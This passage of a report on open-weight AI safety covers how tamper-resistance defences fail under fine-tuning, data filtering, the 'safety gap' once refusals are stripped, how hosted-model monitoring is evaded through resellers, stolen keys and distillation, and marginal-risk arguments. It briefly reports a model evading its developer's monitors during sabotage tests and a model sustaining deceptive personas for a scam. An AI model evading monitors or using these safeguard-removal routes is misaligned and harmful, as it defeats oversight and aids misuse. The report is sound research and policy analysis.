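Representation Noising and TAR were supposed to remove information, but Qi and colleagues found good evidence that they had mostly hidden it. Fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples restored much of the model's ability to answer harmful questions, which Representation Noising had suppressed. With TAR, training on text about biology the model was meant to remember restored much of its score on the material it was meant to forget. Training can't teach a model facts that the text doesn't contain, so the knowledge must still have been in the model.

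The original TAR results also averaged over attacks, which makes sense for accidents but not for security. Of the 28 attacks in a later version of the paper, 20 were variations on one approach, and the two that most clearly broke the defence made up only one-fourteenth of the average. Qi and colleagues prefer narrow claims like the ratings for safes, some of which certify that a safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. Such claims would be more honest, but a burglar risks being interrupted, whereas someone with a copy of the weights can take as long as they like and practise on as many copies as they want.

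Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested what happens when the attacker takes longer. They surveyed fifteen defences, most of them published since 2025, and found two broad strategies. Some try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour at all. Others try to make harmful training ruin the model's general ability, so that the attacker ends up with a useless model. Both strategies depend on a limited representation of the attacker, such as a short simulated attack, and nothing enforces the protection once the weights are public.

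Researchers applied six defences to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and ran the same attack for 3,375 steps. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1 under the most aggressive setting, the defended models had final harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended one. A developer can't fix this by simulating longer attacks before release, because an attacker can run an even longer one afterwards.

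One defence, a method called VAA, did hold on one model. It kept harmfulness on Zephyr-7B below 0.07 throughout, but the defended model started with 42.5% accuracy on general tests, compared with 66.4% for the undefended version. On another model, harmfulness rose despite VAA, but general accuracy fell from 45.5% to 25.5%, which would still frustrate an attacker who wanted a capable assistant. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once and with one set of harmful examples, so small differences between the defences mean little, although the direction was the same every time.

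Hossain and colleagues found a similar pattern with a partly different set of defences. Most left the model about as harmful after an attack as it would have been without them. TAR lowered one model's worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but it also reduced that model's general-knowledge score before any attack from 45% to about 18%, partly because some answers were in the wrong format and partly because others were wrong. They also cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while the best result when other teams tested them was several hundred.

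An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, used well-known methods that involve no fine-tuning to attack models with these defences. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the case. As before, the attacks worked because the knowledge was still in the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* similarly argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete test of a safeguard, because people who run a model themselves have cheaper options.

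Tests have improved in response. *TamperTest*, for example, measures a model's safety throughout an attack instead of only before and after, so a developer can see whether a defence prevents the harm or just delays it. So far, the better tests have mostly shown that the defences are weak.

### Leaving the knowledge out

If a model tends to regain knowledge after it is removed, developers can instead leave that knowledge out of training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on unfiltered text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The filter searched every document for terms on a blocklist. One version discarded any document containing at least two of these terms, which removed about 8.4% of the main training data. In a gentler version, used for the last phase of training,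 a small language model reviewed the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on biological-threat questions and about as well on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models still resisted relearning this material, and the team reported a more than tenfold improvement over the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions unchanged. The same training quickly disabled circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text.

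The full attack of ten thousand steps took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run a few thousand more. They think good training data will be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP questions and accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to produce, and they are only harmless stand-ins for the real material. It seems plausible that getting the data would be hard for a lone novice, but it may be less of an obstacle for a state programme, which may already employ the experts and hold the documents.

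Later work mostly supports filtering, though the evidence comes from small models or other fields. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced ability in the unwanted subject more in larger models. It also discusses Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, whose developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Fine-tuning on the missing genomes improved some of the model's hazardous abilities. It is unclear how much protection the filtering gave, because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

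Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to strengthen filtering by also training the model against the unwanted subject while it learned everything else. They used medicine as a harmless test case. To bring their 1-billion-parameter model up to an unfiltered model's level on medical papers, an attacker would need more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. Larger models gave a better trade-off between resisting attack and keeping the knowledge the developer wanted. But a billion parameters is tiny by current standards, and the published attacks on TAR are a good reason to withhold judgment until other teams have tried to break this method.

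Filtering also has side effects. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents can discard a lot of good text. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss on standard benchmarks, but they warn that removing so much data may affect a model in ways that benchmarks miss. They also didn't train their models as chat assistants or make them competitive with other models of the same size. It is still unclear how well filtering would work on a frontier model.

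Filtering training data probably works better against some dangers than others. Filtering toxic text has not reliably made models harder to misuse, and in some studies the filtered models were easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, but not on general tendencies such as a willingness to comply. If so, filtering is well suited to biology but poorly suited to cybersecurity, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skills as writing and repairing programs. A developer could hardly remove those skills without ruining the model for programmers.

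### Information that arrives later

Filtering training data limits what a model knows, but the model can still use information that someone gives it later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract. A user can supply such a text directly or connect the model to a search tool that finds it.

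Circuit breaking helped here because it made the model bad at using hazardous text, even when the text contained the answer. Combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. But none of the models withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the hazardous text.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that somebody who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model adds little. That is fair for their own test, because they wrote questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the abstract at hand. Correct answers show that the model can read, but not that it can help with anything difficult. The reply is weaker for a frontier model, which might combine dozens of papers, notice where they conflict and work out why an experiment failed. A novice with the same papers couldn't do that. A model's ignorance of the facts therefore protects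 less as its general reasoning improves.

A developer that hosts its model could use this limit to its advantage by serving a filtered model to everyone and giving only vetted scientists access to a database of the missing material. Releasing the weights removes this control, because anyone can then build such a database and connect the model to it.

### The safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues define the safety gap as the difference between what a model will do with its safeguards and without them. Ideally, they would measure it by asking the model realistic dangerous questions and having experts check the answers. As far as they know, no such test exists, and publishing one could be dangerous. So they use a simpler measure, multiplying the model's accuracy on WMDP questions by the share of openly dangerous requests it answers.

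Suppose a model gets 70% of the knowledge questions right and answers 10% of dangerous requests. Its score is 0.07. If it answers 95% of dangerous requests once the safeguards are removed, its score rises to about 0.67, and the safety gap is 0.60.

Dombrowski and colleagues measured the gap in two families of open-weight models, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They removed the Llama models' safeguards by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. The gap grew with model size, because larger models contain more knowledge that becomes available when their refusals are removed.

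Developers who test only the released version would miss this, because a small model and a large one look equally safe if both refuse nearly everything. In mid-2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI ran such tests on gpt-oss the following month.

The measure is rough. A model that knows nothing about biology but answers every request would score 0.25, because guessing earns 25% on the knowledge questions. A small gap can mean that the model was filtered well and has little harmful knowledge to release, or that it never refused, so a developer also needs the score without safeguards. With its safeguards in place, Moonshot's Kimi K3 attempted the cyberattack tasks that UK AISI and CAISI set, so there may have been hardly any gap on those tasks.

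### Whether removable safeguards are worth having

Refusal training is still useful on an open-weight model, even though people can strip out the refusals so cheaply. Most people who download a model use it unmodified, and many more use it through an app that somebody else has built. A teenager who asks for something dangerous on impulse will usually get a refusal and may not try again. Refusals also protect companies that want a well-behaved model.

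Stronger defences can add some protection even if they fail against experts. Hossain and colleagues tested a defence called Booster against an attack limited to 64 steps, with harmful examples making up only 2% of the data. Once they had tuned Booster for that attack, it cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but it still failed against the full attack. Qi and colleagues also count protection against accidental damage as real progress, provided the developer says plainly that this is all it offers.

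A safeguard that is expensive to remove may still offer little protection, because casual users don't have to remove it themselves. If removal cost $50,000, almost everyone would be deterred, but once one person paid and shared the modified model, others could download it for free. A developer should therefore ask what removal would cost the most capable person who might share the result, and give much less weight to what it would cost a typical user.

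Safeguards still have some benefit after someone shares a copy of the model with them stripped out, because people have to look for that copy, trust it and find hardware that can run it, and some won't bother. How much this matters depends on the harm. For scams or harassment, where the damage grows with the number of people involved, safeguards that deter half of them prevent roughly half of the damage. For a biological weapon, where a single success could kill a great many people, deterring less determined people does almost nothing, since the person most likely to succeed is also the one most likely to look for the stripped copy.

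For dangers of that second kind, a developer that plans to publish weights should assume that others will remove the refusals. It can count on filtering for some protection, because anyone who wants to share a stripped copy would first have to find the missing material and train the model on it. How much protection it assumes should depend on how long the filtering withstood attacks by an outside team with good data, a search tool and no fixed limit on training.

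## Monitoring and revocation: whether misuse can be seen and access cut off

Since a determined attacker can remove most safeguards built into the weights, a developer has a strong reason to keep a dangerous model on its own servers, where the developer can monitor use and cut off access. To stop misuse this way, it has to know who the user is, see what they are doing, recognise that it is harmful, act in time and keep them from coming back. If each of these five steps worked nine times in ten and the failures were independent, all five would work only about 59% of the time.

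Most of the public evidence comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the most notable cases, and it could only pick from those it had caught. These cases are good evidence of how monitoring fails, but not of how often it fails.

### Knowing the user

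Anthropic does not offer its Claude models in China, Russia or Iran. People there often reach the models through resellers, which open accounts with false names and stolen cards and pass their customers' requests along. One reseller account that Anthropic found was serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer took about an hour to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox.

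Some attackers use a real customer's account through its API key, a string of characters that lets a program use a hosted model, with the usage billed to the key's owner. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist wrote a tool that searched public software packages for exposed keys and switched between them, so that the attacks blended in with the owners' normal traffic.

When an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, Anthropic can require identity verification, and it bans accounts that fail. The check does little to stop someone using a stolen key, because the key's owner would pass. Criminals can also get around identity checks. One group in the report sent people to a copy of another service's verification page, let them prove who they were, and took over the verified session.

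### Seeing the use

Some business customers pay for zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider doesn't store their prompts and answers. They may have good reasons, such as medical confidentiality. But a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, some at military institutes, covert access to Claude also used a zero-retention service, to hide the content of its traffic. It routed that traffic through the United States to hide its location. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request from one of the scientists for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The classifier could do this because it screens requests as they arrive, but investigators have much less evidence when earlier conversations weren't stored.

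A host also sees only its own part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages. For requests that Claude would refuse, the chikungunya platform used a competitor's more permissive model.

### Recognising the harm

Anthropic uses versions of Claude as misuse classifiers, which look for particular kinds of violation during a conversation. A flag can change how the model answers or lead to action against the account. Since 2025, Anthropic has also run slower, more powerful classifiers that look for jailbreaks afterwards for the most dangerous subjects.

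A classifier that reads one exchange at a time can miss harm that is visible only across many exchanges. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, with no sign that the user was being deceived into paying. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled, including some where the user disclosed a serious illness.

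Another difficulty with biology is that the same work can serve a vaccine or a weapon. Two researchers used Claude to study and redesign toxins, mostly unimpeded. Anthropic had built its classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, so the classifier let this newer work through by design. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't judge a skilled user's intentions, and that frontier biology skills can be offered safely only to vetted people.

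A researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but only with two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on the stronger ones robustly block such work. Anthropic judged that the help they gave was mostly clerical.

Hosts also watch for harm that the model causes without a malicious user. OpenAI checks every session in which GPT-6 Astra uses tools, partly by reading the model's written reasoning, which has become less revealing. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage.

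### Why most flags are false

Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are harmful, and the classifier catches 95 of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless requests, so only about one in 106 flagged requests is harmful.

If those requests arrived in a single day and a reviewer needed five minutes for each flag, checking them all would take about 840 hours, or a day's work for 105 people. More than 99% of what they read would be harmless, so they could easily miss a real case of misuse. Automatic bans would avoid this work, but could lock thousands of innocent people out of their accounts every day.

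Catching more of the harmful requests would barely help, since even a classifier that caught all of them would produce only one real flag in 101. Lowering the false-flag rate would help more, but it would have to fall to about one in 100,000 before half the flags were real. A second check can bring the share of real flags close to half. If a slower classifier keeps 95% of the real flags and only 1% of the false ones, about 90 real and 100 false flags remain. This estimate is optimistic, because wording that fools one classifier will often fool the other.

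Counting flags by account also helps. In this example, a harmless account that sends 1,000 requests should get about one flag, so an account with 30 is worth reviewing. The method needs stored records, and it works badly when a reseller combines many people's requests in one account or an attacker spreads requests over hundreds of accounts.

In practice, false flags fall mostly on people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes high refusal rates for security professionals across the leading models. When a classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic routes it to a weaker model. Anthropic retrained the classifier in August 2026, which cut these diversions for harmless questions by about 85%, according to Forkast. Requests about virology and drug design still go to the weaker model.

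### Acting in time and keeping people out

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, up from the 690,000 Anthropic reported a year earlier. It is hard to say how much of the rise reflects more misuse, because the newer total covers breaches of the terms of service and the country rules, and one reseller can open thousands of accounts. Users filed 398,000 appeals and won 42,000, a little over one in ten. The number of mistaken bans is probably higher, since some people leave without appealing.

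Serious cases make up a tiny part of these totals. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, selecting those with enough detail to analyse. About two-thirds had used AI for offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). OpenAI (2025), which counts networks instead of accounts, disrupted more than 40 between February 2024 and October 2025.

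Neither kind of total shows how quickly a company reacts. Individual cases in Anthropic's September report give some idea.

| Operation | How long it ran | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivist using stolen API keys | A month | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets and took records of political donors and party members |
| Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters | About three weeks on one stolen key | Broke into a French retail chain and continued attacks on a non-profit |
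| Dating-app scam | At least two weeks | At least 25,000 people talked to the invented personas |
| Bird-flu research from an unsupported country | Several weeks | No known harm; limited help with planning and data analysis |

Attacks can be much faster than that. In another ShinyHunters case, the attackers went from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Only a block during the conversation could have protected that company, though a ban weeks later still protects future victims.

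Companies also depend on outsiders to notice misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. The scammers may have dealt with hundreds of targets, and nobody knows how much money they took. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from a group that tracks the Wagner mercenaries.

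Banned users often return. After Anthropic banned the chikungunya platform's accounts and helped take down its relays, the operator regained access within days. Within weeks it was developing the platform through ordinary subscriptions under new identities. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian influence operation that also returned. Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them and ban those accounts together. This makes returning more expensive, though a well-funded group can still afford it.

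### Vetted access

A defender testing a network and a criminal attacking it may type the same request. Vetted-access programmes therefore check who the user is and loosen the safeguards for those they approve.

In Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security work, the Blue tier switches off the outer filters on the general models, and the Red tier gives access to models trained for security research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models complied with a set of advanced requests, such as getting around a login system. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them. Blue access raised this only to 2.0%, because the model's own refusals remained. The Red tier's GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0%.

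Members verify their identity, make legal declarations and accept monitoring. Since September, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device for logging in. Fortune (2026) reported that the small group first given access to Astra's full cyber abilities included the US government and operators of critical infrastructure, though OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

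Anthropic has a similar Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. Independent researchers can get only the Defense Access tier, according to Anthropic's instructions for applicants. An earlier application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero data retention, which makes sense if Anthropic is removing blocks and relying on its records instead.

Biology programmes are less developed. Anthropic is working with the US government to give life scientists access to its Mythos-class models and has enrolled the first participants. OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program admits selected institutions that already have a service agreement, and OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI acknowledges that its normal safeguards can cause "high friction" for legitimate researchers.

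Vetting improves the odds in the base-rate example, because fewer members should be malicious and the host can ask a member about a suspicious request. But it also makes each approved account more valuable to a thief, and the host can't tell from credentials what someone will do. The bird-flu researcher worked in a credible institution, so they might have passed vetting if the programme had been open to their country.

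### Theft and distillation

A thief who copies a hosted model's weights escapes all of these controls. For Astra, OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the weights and isolated its systems more strictly. There is little public evidence about how well such defences work. In the best-documented attempt on an unreleased model in 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to a pre-release Claude model, all of which failed. The group wanted access to the model, and Anthropic does not report that it tried to copy the weights.

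Distillation is slower but better documented. A developer puts questions to a strong model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Companies do this legitimately with their own models. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese developers of doing it to Claude covertly, through fake accounts, resellers or bought transcripts, and published totals for five of them.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
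|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Alibaba's campaign used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts and reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts, Alibaba moved to another. The most valuable material was Claude's step-by-step reasoning, which Anthropic tries to hide by returning a coded reference in its place. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the reference, started a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text.

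Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 in ten days and showed its customers Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model.

Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to extract cyber skills from Fable, but gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff switched to an older Claude model and another US company's best model, which they thought had weaker protections. Strict safeguards can therefore protect one host's model, but others can still get much the same skills from a host with laxer ones.

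These figures call for some caution because Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and made the identifications itself. The totals also don't measure how much a rival learned. Z.ai, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. A distilled model is an imitation, and its developer still needs a good model to train.

A rival can imitate a model by training its own on the original's answers, which is called distillation, but the new model doesn't inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic's research found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biology or cyber abilities even when the exchanges it trains on contain little about either subject. Banning the accounts used to collect the answers stops further collection, but the rival keeps those it already has. If it trains a model on them and publishes the weights, anyone can download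 a model with some of the abilities that the first developer restricted with classifiers.

### What can replace monitoring for open weights

A developer that publishes weights gives up nearly all ability to see misuse and cut off access. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to reach ChatGPT from China. OpenAI could read their prompts and ban the accounts. OpenAI also notes that the Chinese strategy for such operations favours open-weight models run locally, where it would have seen nothing.

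Tse and colleagues list several partial replacements. One is a text watermark, a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that software can detect. It could help a social network spot machine-written posts. But whoever runs the model can remove the watermark, and it doesn't help when the output never becomes public, as with a private search for software flaws.

Fingerprints identify the model itself. A developer can mark the weights so that altered copies remain recognisable, or compare two models to see whether one descends from the other. This could show that a company's supposedly new chatbot is a stripped version of an older model. However, someone must first find and test the copy, and a skilled person can defeat both methods with some effort.

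Platforms such as Hugging Face and ModelScope are better placed to act because they can check who downloads a model, and look for and remove versions that no longer refuse harmful requests. They can't control a model after it has been downloaded, and people who upload modified versions often leave out the original restrictions on use.

Developers can also share incident reports. Misuse of a hosted model may show what people are doing with a similar open one, and an early warning can help likely victims prepare. Of these measures, sharing reports seems the most useful against serious attackers because it doesn't need their cooperation, but it can't cut off their access. For this reason, Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that developers should not publish the weights of frontier models at all.

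### The case against monitoring

Monitoring lets a company read what people send to its model, which can include sensitive information. In requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed on to it, Anthropic found working passwords for a Russian government database and camera records of one person's movements around Chengdu. The people who typed those requests didn't know that Anthropic would receive them. Anthropic shares findings from its investigations with governments and regards secrets that researchers accidentally reveal as useful intelligence. That may well prevent attacks, but it gives a foreign ministry or a dissident good reason to prefer a model that nobody else can monitor.

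Identity checks also exclude people. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares vetted access with the rules that make banks identify their customers, and points out that vetting rules out anonymous security research. A scientist in an unsupported country may have no legitimate way to get access, whatever the work is for. Anthropic did not claim that the scientists whose accounts it banned meant harm.

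Users also depend on one company's judgement, and may not know when the company has exercised it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that Anthropic agreed to tell people when it rejected or downgraded their requests on national security grounds. Until then, a Fable user could get a worse answer without knowing why.

These objections are strongest for models that could do little damage. Toh and Jain would let people use such models anonymously and require identification and records only as capability rises. Regulators, rather than developers, would set the levels. The rules would then depend less on a company's commercial interests, but privacy would still be at risk because some governments also want to read people's conversations. Kembery and Reed suggest that developers publish the conditions for granting and revoking access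 in advance. This would help even without a regulator, because a researcher who lost access could point to any condition the company had ignored.

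## Added risk, and whom a delay holds back

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up monitoring how the model is used, and it often defends the choice by arguing that people could already do the same harm with other tools. OpenAI reasoned partly this way about gpt-oss. The argument depends on marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of open-weight models as the increase in risk from deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow.

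Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating the added risk from open models. An analyst names the threat and the people behind it, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six didn't show that open models had increased the risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

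Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had free tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long been able to make such images in Photoshop, but they could fine-tune an open image generator to depict a particular person and share a version that needed no skill and ran on a phone.

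The judgement about software flaws has held up poorly. It relied on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that AI would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search for flaws with open models. Two years later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 took over a whole simulated company network in one of ten attempts.

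### The argument and its premises

The usual argument for release is that a comparable capability is already available, so the release would add little risk, and that this small increase is acceptable.

Two models with similar scores may not be equally useful to an attacker. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the strongest closed models seem to outperform Kimi K3 more in carrying a long operation through setbacks than in basic security knowledge. A knowledge test could therefore give such models similar scores when only one can reliably finish an attack.

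Availability also depends on the attacker. A hosted model is a good substitute for open weights if the attacker has stolen API keys and a working jailbreak, but a poor one if the classifiers stop them. A developer that names a hosted model as the substitute for its open weights should therefore account for the hosted model's safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues also warn against assuming that those safeguards work.

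A release can add to the risk by making a capability cheaper, even when an equally capable substitute exists. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compares the prices of two models on security tasks that both always solved. At advertised prices, the closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Anthropic's.

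The added risk can also grow after the developer has measured it. Tse and colleagues give DeepSeek's R1 as an example, because better reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can still jailbreak the model. A developer may also justify releasing a model's weights by pointing to a hosted substitute. If the host later fixes or withdraws that substitute, the open weights may become the easiest remaining route to misuse.

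Whether a small added risk is acceptable depends on the benefits of the release and how much risk already exists. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework is not a complete basis for release decisions. It doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits, account for what is lost by withholding a model, or cover harms nobody has thought of.

### When small increases add up

Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of completing some dangerous task with 2023 technology, and each of ten successive models raises that chance by one percentage point. Every developer can truthfully report that its model adds only one point to what was already available. After the tenth release the chance is 11%, even though no single release looked reckless.

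The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. *marginal risk is bs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that competition speeds it up. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% a month, the total rises by about 10% a month and more than triples in a year. A company can also pass the test by splitting one large jump into several small releases.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. In the example above, the tenth model adds ten points against the pre-AI baseline and one against the post-AI baseline. The paper's review of developers' safety policies found that they were inconsistent about which baseline they meant. According to *Open Problems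 in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most mature safety-critical industries measure risk against a stable baseline, whereas AI developers have no shared one.

A company might also drop a safeguard because a competitor has dropped it, reasoning that users could get the same answers elsewhere. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the research organisation GovAI, explains why total risk could still rise. Accidents such as bad health advice tend to increase with the number of users, so a second careless product can harm more people. One company's decision could also lead many others to relax their safeguards at once.

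Defenders of the marginal test can correctly reply that withholding one model does not remove the risk other models have already created, which is a good reason to ask what a delay would achieve. But a model released today becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* makes a related criticism of OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss, calling it "based on a moving target". Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models without comparable evaluations.

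Another reply is that defences improve as well. The 2025 international report acknowledges that stronger defences could keep marginal risk low even as models become more capable. This argument is strongest for software, where a patch closes a flaw for everyone who installs it. A developer relying on it should be able to name the defences that have improved since the last release.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce by less burdensome means. Keeping open models behind the frontier would leave hospitals, small firms and public agencies renting essential technology from a few companies. That drawback is real, and the marginal test leaves it out. But the commentary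 also relied on the claim that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, which the cyber results of 2026 have made out of date. Its demand for confident evidence is also easier to accept when a developer can reverse the decision if the evidence arrives late.

A fixed ceiling on total risk is the best answer to the problem of accumulation. The 2025 international report recommends that companies or regulators first decide how much total risk is tolerable, then measure each addition against that limit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects any policy that makes an open-weight release depend on comparison with earlier ones. That seems too strong, because the comparison still helps to show whether withholding the model would prevent anything, even though it can't show whether the total risk is tolerable. If the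 total is already too high and one developer's restraint would not lower it, the remedy has to come from governments or an agreement among developers.

### Inkling: the argument in use

On 15 July 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published the weights of Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters that accepts text, images and audio. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains the decision. Inkling was not among the most capable models, so the company mainly asked whether releasing the weights would add material risk beyond that posed by existing open-weight models.

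Internal tests of Inkling had three parts. The first measured what the model knew about weapons and cyberattacks, and whether it could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The second tested how it responded to direct requests for harmful content and whether it behaved harmfully when using tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar but harmless ones in text, images and audio across 17 languages. In all three, Inkling performed similarly to other open-weight models.

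Four outside organisations tested the model before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI studied conversations with vulnerable users, including those at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research tested for behaviour that could put the model beyond human control, such as scheming and sabotage.

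According to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab also ran a fine-tuning study to estimate the worst case and tested versions of Inkling whose refusals it had suppressed. The company concluded that Inkling gave no material help beyond what the open-weight ecosystem already offered. The model did sometimes comply with harmful requests framed as role-play, and the company advised anyone building on it to add their own filters.

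The premise about substitutes is fairly well supported here. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download, scored 82.7% on a test of command-line work and 40.1% on a set of difficult academic questions, while Inkling scored 63.8% and 29.7%. These are general tests, but the results make it less likely that Inkling led in dangerous skills. Audio is harder to compare because the model card gives no audio scores for other open-weight models. Thinking Machines did consider whether accepting several kinds of input, or being easy to customise, could make harmful abilities easier to use.

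The conclusion is weaker as a judgement of total risk because Thinking Machines compared Inkling with other open-weight models. Inkling could pass that comparison even if those models were already too dangerous. The company treats the method as unfinished, and its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* lists estimating worst-case and marginal risk among the open problems it will fund, with up to $50,000 of computing credits per grant.

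For future models, the company proposes to choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each step. It might begin with a monitored API, hosted fine-tuning or access for vetted defenders, and widen access as it learns more. It would also check whether outside defences are ready, so a model it holds back today could become safe enough to publish later. This order is sensible, but the proposal doesn't settle how much evidence is enough. A developer that requires little evidence could release open weights almost immediately, and it could not reverse that step, as it could the earlier ones, if new evidence showed the release was unsafe.

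### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

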